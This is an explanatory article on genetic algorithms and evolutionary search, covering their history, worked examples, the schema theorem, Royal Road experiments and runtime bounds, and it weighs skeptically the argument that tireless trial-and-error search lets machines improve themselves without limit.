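# Genetic algorithms and tireless trial-and-error search as a route to machine self-improvement

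## What evolutionary search is, and why tirelessness might matter

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that solve problems by repeated trial and error. A program makes a batch of candidate solutions, scores them, keeps some of the better ones, makes altered copies of those, and repeats the process. The best-known method is the genetic algorithm, modeled on natural selection, which the computer scientist John Holland and his students developed at the University of Michigan in the 1960s and 1970s. Engineers use these methods to lay out circuits, schedule jobs in workshops, and shape parts that nobody knows how to design from first principles. In some recent systems, a language model writes the altered copies, whereas older systems relied on random changes.

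Evolutionary search also features in an argument about the future of machines. A computer can repeat the search loop day and night without getting tired or bored. If it is improving a program, especially the program that does the searching, it may seem able to keep improving itself for as long as it has power. This would require the search to keep finding improvements, which depends on the problem and needs evidence beyond the fact that computers don't tire.

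### The loop and its vocabulary

A baker can use the loop to improve a bread recipe without knowing any chemistry or why one loaf comes out better than another. The baker makes ten loaves, each with a small change to the flour, the water or the time in the oven, and tastes them. The baker then throws out the seven worst recipes, writes new versions of the other three, sometimes taking the flour from one and the oven time from another, and bakes again the next day. The method needs only a way of writing recipes down that allows small changes, a way of telling better from worse, and patience.

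Melanie Mitchell's *Genetic Algorithms* (1995) explains the technical version with a robot that has to get from an entrance to an exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits encode each move (00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward, 11 for right), so a string of 200 bits encodes a whole route. Each string is a candidate's genome, which Mitchell calls a "chromosome", and the current strings make up the population. A fitness function scores each candidate. In this example, the robot follows the route, and the fewer steps there are between where it stops and the exit, the higher the candidate's fitness. The program or experiment that computes the score is the evaluator, and making and scoring one candidate is one trial.

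New candidates arise in two ways. Mutation changes a single candidate, for instance by flipping the second bit of 00000100 to give 01000100. Recombination, also called crossover, builds new candidates out of parts of old ones. If 10000100 and 11111111 swap everything after the third bit, the results are 10011111 and 11100100. Selection decides which candidates get to be parents. The simple genetic algorithm puts these together as follows:

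1. Make a population of random strings.
2. Compute the fitness of every string.
3. Pick two parents at random, giving fitter strings a better chance. A string may serve as a parent more than once.
4. With some fixed probability, cross the two over at a random point; otherwise copy them as they are. Then flip each bit of the two offspring with a very small probability, such as one in a thousand.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are as many offspring as there were strings to begin with. Replace the old population with the new one and return to step 2.

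Each pass is a generation, and a typical run lasts from 50 to 500 generations or more. Nearly every step involves chance, so two runs on the same problem will usually differ in detail. Selection in this scheme also depends partly on chance, so a poor string can become a parent, though it is unlikely to. If each bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping, mutation leaves a 200-bit route unchanged about four times in five.

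### From Turing's child machine to evolved programs

Alan Turing (1950) compared building intelligent machines to evolution well before Holland's work. He wanted to program a computer that could pass for a person in written conversation. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that at that rate about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, if they discarded nothing. To get there faster, he proposed writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would be much simpler, and then educating it.

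Nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes in the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution because the "survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages", and an intelligent experimenter ought to be able to speed it up. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for random mutations, since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

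Turing thought random search was better than systematic search for a learning machine, because a great many different behaviours would probably satisfy the teacher. Suppose the task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can count upward from 51 or draw numbers at random. Counting may have to cross an enormous stretch with no solutions. Random drawing may repeat numbers, but it doesn't require a record of the numbers already tried.

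The first engineering successes came from Berlin, where in 1964 three students at the Technical University, Peter Bienert, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, wanted to reduce the drag on bodies in a wind tunnel, a problem too hard for the mathematics of the day. They called their method the evolution strategy. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) describes its two rules: change all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, and keep the new version only if it is no worse than the old one. In June 1964 the students tried this on a jointed plate in turbulent air, and it did better than two standard numerical methods, one that adjusted a single variable at a time and one that followed the local slope. Schwefel is describing his own work here, but later uses of the method support his account. In one of them, experimenters designed a nozzle for hot water that flashes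 into steam. They let the number of segments change as well as their widths, by duplicating and deleting "genes". The best nozzle had such an odd shape that it took some time for anyone to understand the flow inside it.

In those experiments one parent had one offspring. Holland worked with whole populations and gave recombination a central part. His 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, proposed that good candidates contain good partial solutions, or building blocks, which crossover tries in new combinations. According to *Adaptive Computation*, a survey of Holland's legacy, how far real adaptive systems work this way is still disputed. The survey stresses that Holland mainly wanted a general theory of adaptation rather than an optimisation tool. He held that adaptation never reaches a final best state, and in that respect a genetic algorithm with a fixed fitness function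 is narrower than the process he had in mind.

Around 1990, John Koza at Stanford developed genetic programming, which applies the method to computer programs. The candidates are programs of varying size and shape, and crossover swaps a piece of one for a piece of another. A program's fitness depends on how well it does its job when it runs. In one demonstration, Koza used the method to recover a known economic equation from noisy data. For self-improvement, this step matters more than any other in the early history because an evolutionary search is itself a program. Once programs can be candidates, the search program can in principle be one of them.

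### The argument from tirelessness

The observation that machines do not tire is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a fictional writer warns his countrymen that "the machine is brisk and active, when the man is weary". He adds that machines need no sleep and that their patience never gives out.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom repeated the point in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a list of ten advantages of digital minds that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Brains tire after a few hours of work and start to decay permanently after a few decades, while microprocessors do neither. This takes up only one sentence of the list, in an entry on hardware advantages other than speed, size and memory. Other entries are more relevant to trial and error. Software is easy to edit, so one can change a setting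 and see what happens, and easy to copy, so many such experiments can run side by side.

Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, argues that a mind free of the procrastination, boredom, mental fatigue and burnout that people suffer "would have a clear advantage over humans". A digital copy of a human brain might get tired as the original did, but its operators could save a snapshot of it while it was rested and restore that snapshot whenever it tired. An artificial mind built from scratch might never need boredom at all. Such a mind could use its time to run an evolutionary search on itself. Elsewhere in the paper, Sotala describes how it could make thousands or even millions of modified copies of itself, test them at length, and delete those that were no better.

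Bostrom connects tirelessness with evolutionary search in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. He writes that machines already have superhuman "strength, speed and stamina", and that one possible path to superintelligence is brute force, using genetic algorithms extensively and large amounts of hardware to compensate partly for missing insight. He does not recommend this path, because it could succeed without anyone understanding the result. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, adds that even small advantages can compound very quickly.

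The argument has three premises: trial and error produces improvements, a machine can apply it to itself indefinitely, and each improvement makes the next one easier to find. The conclusion is that the machine will eventually surpass any group of people, who have to stop and sleep.

Taken literally, the absence of fatigue is a small advantage. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them, so never resting gives a machine a factor of a little over four, which five people working in shifts could match. By comparison, a processor switches ten million times faster than a neuron, on Bostrom's figures. A stronger argument is that machines don't get bored. A person who faces ten thousand nearly identical tests, of which perhaps three will help a little, does not start. A machine can therefore run searches that nobody would carry out by hand, and evolutionary search consists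 almost entirely of this kind of work.

### Three claims inside the argument

The argument contains three claims, and each could be true while the others are false:

- The search keeps finding improvements.
- The improvements make the searcher better at searching.
- The result outpaces work that people lead.

In his 1965 diploma thesis, as Beyer and Schwefel recount, Schwefel studied the two-rule strategy on a simple ridge-shaped problem and found that it could get stuck at a local optimum. Such a position is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. To improve further, the search needed a bigger jump than the mutations in use were likely to make, if they could make it at all. Tirelessness helps only if that jump is possible, however improbable, because otherwise the machine will reject the same neighbours for ever. The finding led to the use of continuous variables and a bell-shaped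 distribution of step sizes, which allows an occasional long jump.

Even a search with no such trap can be too large for a machine to try every possibility. Mitchell describes how the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a genetic algorithm with a population of twenty to evolve strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. A strategy that took account of the last three turns needed 70 bits, which allows 2<sup>70</sup> strategies, or about 10<sup>21</sup>. A machine that scored a billion of them every second would need some 37,000 years to score them all. A search on that scale has to rely on scores that guide it toward better strategies, and whether they do depends on the problem and the fitness function, not on how long the machine can run.

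For improvements to make the searcher better, they have to help it find further improvements, and a better nozzle doesn't help find the next nozzle. Sotala defines recursive self-improvement as a mind changing itself in a way that makes it capable of further improvement, and gives the example of a system whose better pattern recognition lets it notice inefficiencies in its own code. Such gains have to be available, and the evaluator has to be able to recognise them. Sotala points out that some modifications might cause harm that appears only in the long run, and that a mind able to rewrite its own motives might end up only seeming to itself to reach its goals, a failure known as wireheading. A tireless system with that fault would keep getting good scores without achieving anything.

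Search methods that can improve themselves in a modest way have existed for decades. Rechenberg showed by simulation that a population could learn to adjust the strength of its own mutations with no outside control. But Beyer and Schwefel report that this early version tended to reduce mutation strength whether or not that was appropriate. Its changes did not reliably improve the search, so Schwefel had to redesign the selection scheme.

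The last of the three claims is a comparison, and John Danaher named its broader form the "Decisive Advantage Thesis" in a 2013 post for IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Human researchers have computers too, so a self-directed machine should be compared with a person using an equally tireless machine. The person adds what Turing said the experimenter adds, the ability to diagnose a problem instead of making blind changes. Turing also noted that a score alone conveys little, because if a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of them. Better ideas about what to compute helped even more than faster hardware on a production-planning benchmark that Sotala cites. Performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with hardware accounting for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms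 for a factor of roughly 43,000.

Extra copies of a machine also can't increase speed without limit. By Amdahl's law, which Sotala also cites, if a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, *n* processors speed up the whole job by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). If nine tenths of the work can run in parallel, the speedup can't exceed tenfold, however many processors are used. A genetic algorithm can score all the members of one generation at the same time, but it can't produce the next generation until it has those scores.

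In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) expected machines to overtake people, but he distinguished running a mind longer or faster from making it more capable. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He allowed that the outcome might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. A self-improving machine would have to find such a rewiring through its own search.

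## How selection, mutation and recombination make progress

Whether a search could ever find something like Vinge's rewiring depends on what happens inside a generation. A generation can be small enough to work through on paper, such as four strings of eight bits, each scored by its number of ones. The best string is obviously 11111111, which makes it easy to see what each step of the loop contributes.

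### One generation by hand

| String | Ones | Chance of winning a tournament of two | Share of a roulette wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 11100100 | 4 | 1 in 3 | 29% |
| B: 00110010 | 3 | 1 in 6 | 21% |
| C: 10000100 | 2 | none | 14% |
| D: 01001111 | 5 | 1 in 2 | 36% |

Tournament selection chooses a parent by drawing two different strings at random and keeping the one with the higher score. Suppose in four tournaments A beats C, D beats B, B beats C, and A beats B. The winners mate in order, A with D and B with A. C has the lowest score, so it can't win a tournament and has no offspring.

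The crossover here is one-point, with a single cut per pair. Cutting A and D after the second bit gives 11001111 and 01100100, which have six and three ones. Cutting B and A after the fifth bit gives 00110100 and 11100010, which have three and four. Each pair of offspring has as many ones in total as its parents had, because crossover only swaps bits between the two strings. It can make one string better and the other worse, and later selection can then drop the worse one.

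Mutation then flips each bit with a chance of one in sixteen, which gives two flips on average across the 32 bits of the offspring. One flip might turn the fourth bit of 11100010 into a one, raising its score to five, while the other turns the third bit of 00110100 into a zero, lowering its score to two. On a string that is already mostly ones, a flip is more likely to lower the score than raise it. Mutation is still useful because crossover could not put a one in a position where all four strings had a zero.

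The last step, elitism, replaces the worst new string with the best old one, so the best score can never fall. The population is now 11001111, 11110010, 01001111 and 01100100. In four trials, its average score has risen from 3.5 to 4.75 and its best score from 5 to 6.

The next generation could produce 11111111. If 11110010 mates with 11001111 and the cut falls in the middle, one of the offspring is 11111111. That pairing succeeds about one time in ten, counting the chances that mutation spoils or completes the result. Mutation alone, starting from 11001111, would have to flip the two zeros and nothing else, which happens about once in 377 attempts. Recombination helps here because each parent has ones where the other has zeros.

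Holland's original scheme used a roulette wheel instead of tournaments. Each string gets a slot sized in proportion to its score, and each spin picks a parent. *A genetic algorithm tutorial* (Whitley, 1994) describes a less random version, in which a string that scores 1.43 times the average, as D does, gets one copy for certain and a 43 percent chance of a second. The weakness of all proportional schemes is that they depend on the scale of the scores, while tournaments depend only on their order. Adding 100 to every score in the table shrinks D's slot to 25.4 percent and increases C's to 24.6, so selection becomes almost random although the order of the strings hasn't changed.

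### Chance and cumulative selection

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins used a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, to show how much selection adds to chance. The line has 28 characters, each a capital letter or a space. A program that types 28 characters at random can produce 27<sup>28</sup> (about 1.2 × 10<sup>40</sup>) different phrases. A machine that had typed ten million phrases a second since the Big Bang would have covered less than a thousandth of a trillionth of them.

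Dawkins's program started with a random phrase, made many copies with occasional errors, kept whichever copy most resembled the target, and repeated the process from that copy. One run reached the target in 43 generations. The first version took about half an hour, and a rewrite in a faster programming language took 11 seconds. Dawkins estimated that the same computer would take about 10<sup>30</sup> years to hit the phrase by pure chance. Compared with that gap, running 160 times faster or without stopping makes hardly any difference.

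The saving arises because each correct letter raises a phrase's score on its own. The search can therefore solve 28 small problems with 27 possible answers each, or 756 possibilities in all, instead of having to get the whole phrase right at once.

The example leaves out the main difficulty of real searches, because its target is known in advance. A program that can compare a phrase with the target could print the target without searching. Dawkins himself called the model misleading in this respect, since evolution has no distant goal. Useful searches can work without a known answer, as when the Berlin students measured drag without knowing the best shape. The example's fitness landscape is also unusually easy to search. Correcting any wrong letter raises the score, so there are no local optima. If the program gave credit only for whole words, METHINKS would have to appear all at once, and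 a random string of eight characters has one chance in about 280 billion of matching it.

### The schema theorem and building blocks

Holland's explanation of genetic algorithms uses patterns called schemas, which fix some positions of a string and leave the others open. For example, the string 11001111 matches both `11******` and `*1**1***`. As Whitley explains, a string of *L* bits matches 2<sup>*L*</sup> − 1 schemas with at least one fixed position, so an eight-bit string matches 255. Scoring one string therefore gives a little information about many schemas, an effect Holland called implicit parallelism.

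The schema theorem gives a lower bound on how many instances of a schema *S* to expect in the next generation. *Schemata and the Schema Theorem* states it in a form equivalent to this:

*N*(*S*, *t* + 1) ≥ *N*(*S*, *t*) × *f*(*S*, *t*) / *F*(*t*) × [1 − *p*<sub>c</sub> · *d* / (*L* − 1) − *o* · *p*<sub>m</sub>]

Here *N* is the number of instances, *f* is their average score, and *F* is the average score of the whole population. The order *o* is the number of fixed positions, and the defining length *d* is the distance between the first and last of them. *p*<sub>c</sub> is the probability of crossover, and *p*<sub>m</sub> is the probability that a given bit mutates. The ratio of scores measures the effect of selection, while the square bracket subtracts the chances that crossover or mutation breaks the pattern. The bound is approximate because it treats small chances of damage as if they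 added up.

In strings of 64 bits, the schema that requires ones in the first eight positions has *o* = 8 and *d* = 7. With *p*<sub>c</sub> = 0.7 and *p*<sub>m</sub> = 0.005, the bracket is 1 − 0.7 × 7/63 − 8 × 0.005, or 0.882. If strings with this pattern score 1.5 times the average, their expected number grows by a factor of at least 1.32, so four copies become about 5.3. If a schema fixes only the first and last bits, every cut falls between those two positions, so the bracket drops to 0.29 and the theorem no longer guarantees any growth.

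Short patterns with few fixed positions and above-average scores therefore multiply. The building-block hypothesis adds that the algorithm finds good solutions by using crossover to join these patterns into longer, better ones. The theorem's formula has no term for the creation of new patterns, although many people took the theorem as support for the hypothesis. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) point out in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* that crossover appears in the formula only as something that slows the spread of good patterns.

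Altenberg (1995) concluded in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* that the schema theorem has "no implications for how well a GA is performing". One of his examples is a landscape in which a single string, the needle, has a high score and all the others, the hay, have the same low score. If the population already contains the needle, the needle's schemas will multiply as the theorem predicts, but crossing it with other strings will mostly produce more hay. The theorem also holds for an encoding that assigns strings to solutions at random, where nobody would expect a genetic algorithm to do better than guessing.

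The theorem also covers only one generation at a time. In the case above, the growth factor of 1.32 depends on the pattern scoring 1.5 times the average. As the pattern spreads, the average rises too, and once every string has the pattern, the ratio is one and growth stops. Multiplying 1.32 by itself fifty times therefore doesn't predict the population after fifty generations.

Altenberg's alternative uses a theorem by the population geneticist George Price to analyze how often offspring beat a given score. A genetic algorithm generally does better than random search at producing very good candidates only if fitter parents are more likely to have very good offspring. This requires mutation and crossover to suit the problem, and Altenberg attributes the whole power of genetic algorithms to that match. Without it, a machine is guessing at random, and the rest of its loop adds little however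 long it runs.

### The Royal Road experiments

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland tested the building-block hypothesis on landscapes designed to suit it, which they called Royal Roads. In the first, a string of 64 bits consists of eight blocks, and a block earns points only when all eight of its bits are ones. Completing a neighbouring pair of blocks, a half or the whole string earns a bonus. They ran a genetic algorithm fifty times with a population of 128. It found the best string after 590 generations on average with crossover, and after 1,022 without. A hill-climber, which keeps a single string and makes small changes to it, never found the best string, even with 256,000 trials per run.

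Mitchell, Holland and Forrest's *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* compares a genetic algorithm with three hill-climbers on a simpler Royal Road without bonuses, a problem built to show the genetic algorithm at its best. Over 200 runs, the genetic algorithm needed 61,334 trials on average. Two hill-climbers that accepted only improvements never succeeded within 256,000 trials. The third, random-mutation hill-climbing, needed 6,179, making it about ten times faster than the genetic algorithm.

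The winner is a very simple search method that flips one random bit, keeps the result if the score is equal or higher, and repeats. Mitchell and Forrest's *Fitness Landscapes* attributes its success to accepting equal scores. When a block has five ones out of eight, no single flip changes the score, so a climber that accepts only improvements gets stuck and must start again from a new random string. The winner moves among equally good strings until it happens to complete a block, and from then on it rejects any flip that would break that block. Its rule is much the same as the one the Berlin students used in 1964.

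The genetic algorithm was slow partly because of hitchhiking. When a string completes a block, its copies spread quickly through the population and carry along any 0s elsewhere in the string. Useful 1s in other strings disappear, and the search has to find them again. Howard and Sheppard note in *The Royal Road Not Taken* (2004) that many studies had found hill-climbing superior on these landscapes and that researchers had offered several explanations, so hitchhiking may not fully account for the result.

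Mitchell and colleagues also worked out how fast a genetic algorithm would be if it behaved as the hypothesis describes. Their idealized version draws a new random string at each step and immediately crosses any newly completed block into a saved string, which keeps every block it gains. On a problem with *N* blocks, it is faster than random-mutation hill-climbing by a factor of about *N*. But it has the same defect as Dawkins's program, because it needs a list of the correct blocks in advance. On a modified 128-bit landscape with gentler rewards, a real genetic algorithm beat the hill-climber, reaching the third of four levels about twice as often. Neither method reached the fourth level within a million trials.

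### Problems where recombination is essential

Despite earlier attempts, for a long time nobody had proved that crossover could make an otherwise hopeless search feasible. Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener proved it in *Real Royal Road Functions*. Of their two constructions, the one for one-point crossover is easier to follow, and Sudholt (2018) explains it in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*.

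A string's score rises with its number of ones and, to a lesser extent, with the length of its longest unbroken run of ones, until two thirds of its bits are ones. Strings with more ones than that score zero, except the string of all ones, which scores highest. With nine bits, a search can climb to 111111000 and to 000111111. Cutting both strings at the same point, anywhere from just after the third bit to just after the sixth, and joining the start of the first to the end of the second gives 111111111. Mutation would have to turn three zeros into ones at once, because strings with seven or eight ones score zero.

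That is not hard with nine bits, but with 90 bits mutation has to flip exactly the right thirty zeros in one step. At the usual average of one flip per string, the chance of this is about one in 10<sup>59</sup>. Jansen and Wegener proved that, for strings of *n* bits, a genetic algorithm with crossover finds the best string in an expected time that grows no faster than about *n*<sup>4</sup>. Methods that use only standard mutation and selection take exponential time in all but a tiny share of runs.

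The proof requires a diverse population, large enough to hold a string for every possible position of the long run of ones. When scores are equal, the algorithm discards duplicates first. Without such a rule, two complementary parents might never be present at the same time.

The landscape is also artificial, and crossover usually helps less on easier landscapes. For the problem in the worked example, where the score is the number of ones, *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (2014) proves that a broad class of genetic algorithms is at least twice as fast as any evolutionary algorithm that uses only standard mutation. Doubling the speed is useful, but adding a second computer would also achieve it.

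Crossover does give exponential speed-ups on other problems. *Crossover Can Guarantee Exponential Speed-Ups in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2023) proves this for searches that pursue several goals at once, and *A Many-Objective Problem Where Crossover Is Provably Indispensable* does so for a widely used algorithm of that kind. Sudholt describes a less contrived case, in which the task is to color the points of a branching tree with two colors so that neighbours match. Painting the whole tree one color solves it, but mutation alone takes exponential time on average because large branches settle on different colors. A tiny population with crossover and a reward for difference needs only polynomial time. The proofs don't show how often good partial solutions to real problems fit together this neatly.

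### How selection uses up variety

Stronger selection speeds up progress at first, but it removes the differences between strings that recombination needs. Suppose one string in a hundred is a copy of the best, and ignore mutation and crossover. In a tournament of two drawn from a large population, another string can win only if neither entrant is a copy of the best. The share of other strings therefore squares every generation, falling from 0.99 to 0.98, then 0.96, and so on. After nine generations, copies of the best string make up more than 99 percent of the population. With tournaments of four, this takes five generations.

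Crossover between identical parents gives identical offspring, so once all members of a population are the same, only mutation can produce anything new. If this happens before the search has explored the possibilities, it is called premature convergence. Sudholt notes that in the worst case the algorithm then behaves like a local search, with the extra work of maintaining many similar strings.

His clearest illustration is a landscape with two equal peaks, one at all zeros and one at all ones. The score is the number of zeros or the number of ones, whichever is larger. A search that starts with random strings could climb toward both peaks, but when the population is small relative to the length of the strings, copies from the first peak usually take over before any string reaches the second. Finding the other peak then requires a mutation that flips every bit at once. Even with twenty-bit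 strings, the chance of that is about one in 10<sup>26</sup> per trial, so running the search longer won't help.

Banning exact duplicates doesn't help either, because strings that differ from the winner in one bit take over instead. A better rule makes each new string compete only with its own parent, which keeps the lines of descent separate. Ten lines find both peaks with a probability of at least 99.8 percent. Other remedies include keeping an archive of past candidates and dividing the population into islands that rarely mix.

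Larger rewards for partial success slowed the search on the first Royal Road landscape. Mitchell and colleagues had expected the search to take longer without the bonuses for completed pairs and halves, which served as stepping stones. Instead, removing them cut the average from 590 generations to 427. With the bonuses, a string that had completed a pair of blocks scored 32, against 8 for a string with a single block. Its copies took over within a few generations, often wiping out blocks that other strings had already completed.

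No setting fully avoids the problem. Mitchell and Forrest explain that selection has to be strong enough to preserve good blocks but weak enough to leave room for different ones. A high mutation rate restores variety but also breaks finished blocks. The right balance depends on the problem being solved and can change during a run.

### Encodings and bloat

A small mutation to a string can greatly change the solution it encodes. Suppose four bits encode a number from 0 to 15 in ordinary binary, and the score is higher the closer the number is to 8. The number 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so getting from one to the other takes four flips. A single flip turns 7 into 3, 5, 6 or 15, all of which are farther from 8. A search that flips one bit at a time and rejects lower scores therefore gets stuck at 7 and never reaches 8.

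A Gray code removes this trap by assigning strings to numbers so that the strings for consecutive numbers always differ by one bit. In the standard version, 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100, so a single flip turns one into the other. The problem and the scores stay the same, but 7 is no longer a local optimum, because only the encoding had made it one. Gray codes aren't always better, however. In *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, Terry Jones and Stephanie Forrest propose a measure that can indicate, among other things, when a Gray code will beat ordinary binary. It uses the relation between a string's score and its distance from the best string, so the best solution must already be known.

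The encoding also affects crossover. Two bits that work well together are more likely to stay together if they are close on the string, which is why the schema theorem includes a penalty for long patterns. Whoever designs the encoding decides which bits are close together, and so builds some knowledge of the problem into the search.

Computer programs are especially hard to encode well because the effect of a swapped piece depends on the program around it. An instruction that doubles a number helps if the number was too small and hurts if it was too large. *The Troubling Aspects of a Building Block Hypothesis for Genetic Programming* raises this as an objection to the idea that evolved programs are built from good parts. Crossover keeps changing the context of each part, so a part that raised the score in one generation may lower it in the next.

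Evolved programs also tend to grow longer over the generations, often well after their scores have stopped improving. This is called bloat. Much of the added code has no effect. For example, a program that computes *x* + 1 gives the same answer however many times it also adds *y* − *y*.

One proposed explanation is that idle code protects a program from crossover. Replacing a random piece of a working program usually damages it. If a program has ten instructions and needs all of them, every replacement affects one it needs. With ninety idle instructions added, replacing a single instruction at random affects a needed one only one time in ten. The longer program scores no better, but more of its offspring work as well as it does, so its descendants spread.

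Another explanation is that far more long programs than short ones produce any given behavior, so a search that drifts among equally good programs will tend toward long ones. Both explanations may apply in the same run.

Programmers limit bloat by capping the length of programs or giving longer programs lower scores. Too tight a cap rules out good programs, and too heavy a penalty favors short programs that do very little. Without either, each trial takes longer than the last, and crossover mostly swaps idle code for other idle code. A machine running such a search for a month could spend most of that time executing instructions that don't affect the result.

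## How many trials a problem needs, and where search stalls

Bloat makes each trial take more computation, but whether a search finishes usually depends on how many trials it needs. Scoring a candidate normally takes far longer than making one, so mathematicians who study evolutionary search count trials instead of seconds and look at how the count grows with the length *n* of the string. If it grows like *n*<sup>2</sup>, doubling the length quadruples the number of trials. If it grows like 2<sup>*n*</sup>, each extra bit doubles the number, so any realistic increase in speed or working hours only makes slightly longer strings practical to search.

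### The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm

The simplest evolutionary algorithm is called the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm because it has one parent and one offspring. It applies the Berlin students' rule to bits, starting with a random string of *n* bits as the parent. In each trial it copies the parent, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/*n*, and replaces the parent with the copy unless the copy scores lower.

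One bit flips per trial on average, but the number varies. Lehre and Oliveto (2017) calculate in *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* that about 37 percent of copies differ from the parent in exactly one bit, about 18 percent differ in two, and another 37 percent don't differ at all. Because any number of bits can flip, any string can arise from any other in one step, so the algorithm always finds the best string eventually. The hill-climber that won on the Royal Road flips exactly one bit at a time and doesn't have this guarantee.

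Suppose the score is the number of ones and *i* zeros remain. A trial succeeds if it flips one of those zeros and nothing else. For any particular zero, the chance of this is (1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which is at least 1/(*en*), where *e* is about 2.718. With *i* zeros to choose from, the chance is at least *i*/(*en*), so the expected wait is at most *en*/*i* trials. Adding up the waits from *n* zeros down to one gives

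*en* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) ≤ *en*(ln *n* + 1)

For 100 bits, the sum on the left is about 1,410 trials, and its main term, *en* ln *n*, is about 1,250. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014) shows that the true average differs from this term by no more than a fixed multiple of *n*. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (Doerr, 2018) implies that, for strings of this length, the chance of needing more than twice *en* ln *n* trials is at most one in a hundred.

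A machine that makes a million trials a second would finish in about a thousandth of a second. If it guessed whole strings at random, it would need 2<sup>100</sup> trials on average, which would take about 40 million billion years.

Progress slows even on this easy landscape. Starting from all zeros, the first fifty ones take at most about 190 trials altogether, while the last one alone can take 272. *Tight Bounds on the Optimization Time of the (1+1) EA* (2011) cites a proof by Sudholt that, at the usual mutation rate, no algorithm relying on mutation alone can find a unique best string on any landscape faster than the (1+1) algorithm finds the all-ones string when fitness is the number of ones.

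A small change in the scoring can make the search take many more trials. If the score counts only the unbroken run of ones at the start of the string, it can rise only when the first zero flips. The algorithm then needs about 0.86*n*<sup>2</sup> trials, or 8,600 for 100 bits, which is still trivial for a computer.

### Gaps that need several bits at once

The Jump function, as defined in *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (Doerr, Le and colleagues, 2017), has a gap of low scores just before the best string. The score rises with the number of ones until only *k* zeros remain, where *k* is the name used here for the gap width. Strings with fewer than *k* zeros score very badly, except the string of all ones, which scores highest. With *n* = 100 bits and *k* = 5, a string with 95 ones scores 100, strings with 96 to 99 ones score between 4 and 1, and the string of all ones scores 105.

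The search reaches 95 ones quickly and then stalls. Every string one flip away scores lower, so the search can improve the score only by flipping all five remaining zeros in one trial and leaving the other 95 bits unchanged. The chance of that is about 1/(*en*<sup>*k*</sup>), so the expected number of trials is about *en*<sup>*k*</sup>. The table gives the wait for a string of 100 bits.

| Bits that must flip together | Expected trials | Time at a million trials a second |
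|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27,000 | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 | 2.7 million | 2.7 seconds |
| 5 | 27 billion | 7.5 hours |
| 7 | 2.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 8.6 years |
| 8 | 2.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 860 years |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 8.6 million years |

Tirelessness helps when the gap is no more than about five bits. Few people would sit through 27 billion failures, but a machine can do it overnight. At ten bits, tirelessness is almost no help, because never resting multiplies the working hours by a little over four, while each extra bit multiplies the work by a hundred. A million machines searching in parallel would cut the wait by a factor of a million, which is enough to offset three more bits.

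A failed trial brings the search no closer to success, so after a million years of failures the expected remaining wait is still 8.6 million years.

The number of trials needed to cross a gap also depends on where it lies, and a gap that would stop a nearly finished search may barely slow one at an earlier stage. Lehre and Oliveto's formulas cover gaps anywhere on the climb. If a five-bit gap comes when fifty zeros remain, the search can cross it by flipping any five of them. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose the five, so the expected wait is under 13,000 trials. The same gap at the very end takes an expected 27 billion trials.

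In a deceptive problem, rising scores lead away from the best solution, as in a maze where walking toward the exit ends at a wall. Lehre and Oliveto mention a trap function on which the (1+1) algorithm needs on the order of *n*<sup>*n*</sup> trials for *n* bits. For 100 bits that is 10<sup>200</sup> trials, while blind guessing needs about 10<sup>30</sup>.

### Crossing the gap with a better method

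The figure of 8.6 million years applies to one algorithm with a mutation rate of 1/*n*. Doerr and colleagues show that raising the rate to *k*/*n* cuts the expected number of trials to about (*e*/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup> × *n*<sup>*k*</sup>. For the ten-bit gap, this reduces the wait from millions of years to a few years. The higher rate slows the climb, because most copies damage several good bits, but the climb takes only a small share of the trials.

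The best rate depends on the width of the gap, which nobody knows in advance. Missing that rate by even a small constant factor slows the search by a factor exponential in *k*. Doerr and colleagues therefore draw a new rate for every trial from a distribution chosen so that most changes are small and a few are very large. This is only modestly slower than using the ideal rate. In their experiments with an eight-bit gap, it was at least 2,000 times faster than the standard rate at every string length they tried, from 20 to 150 bits.

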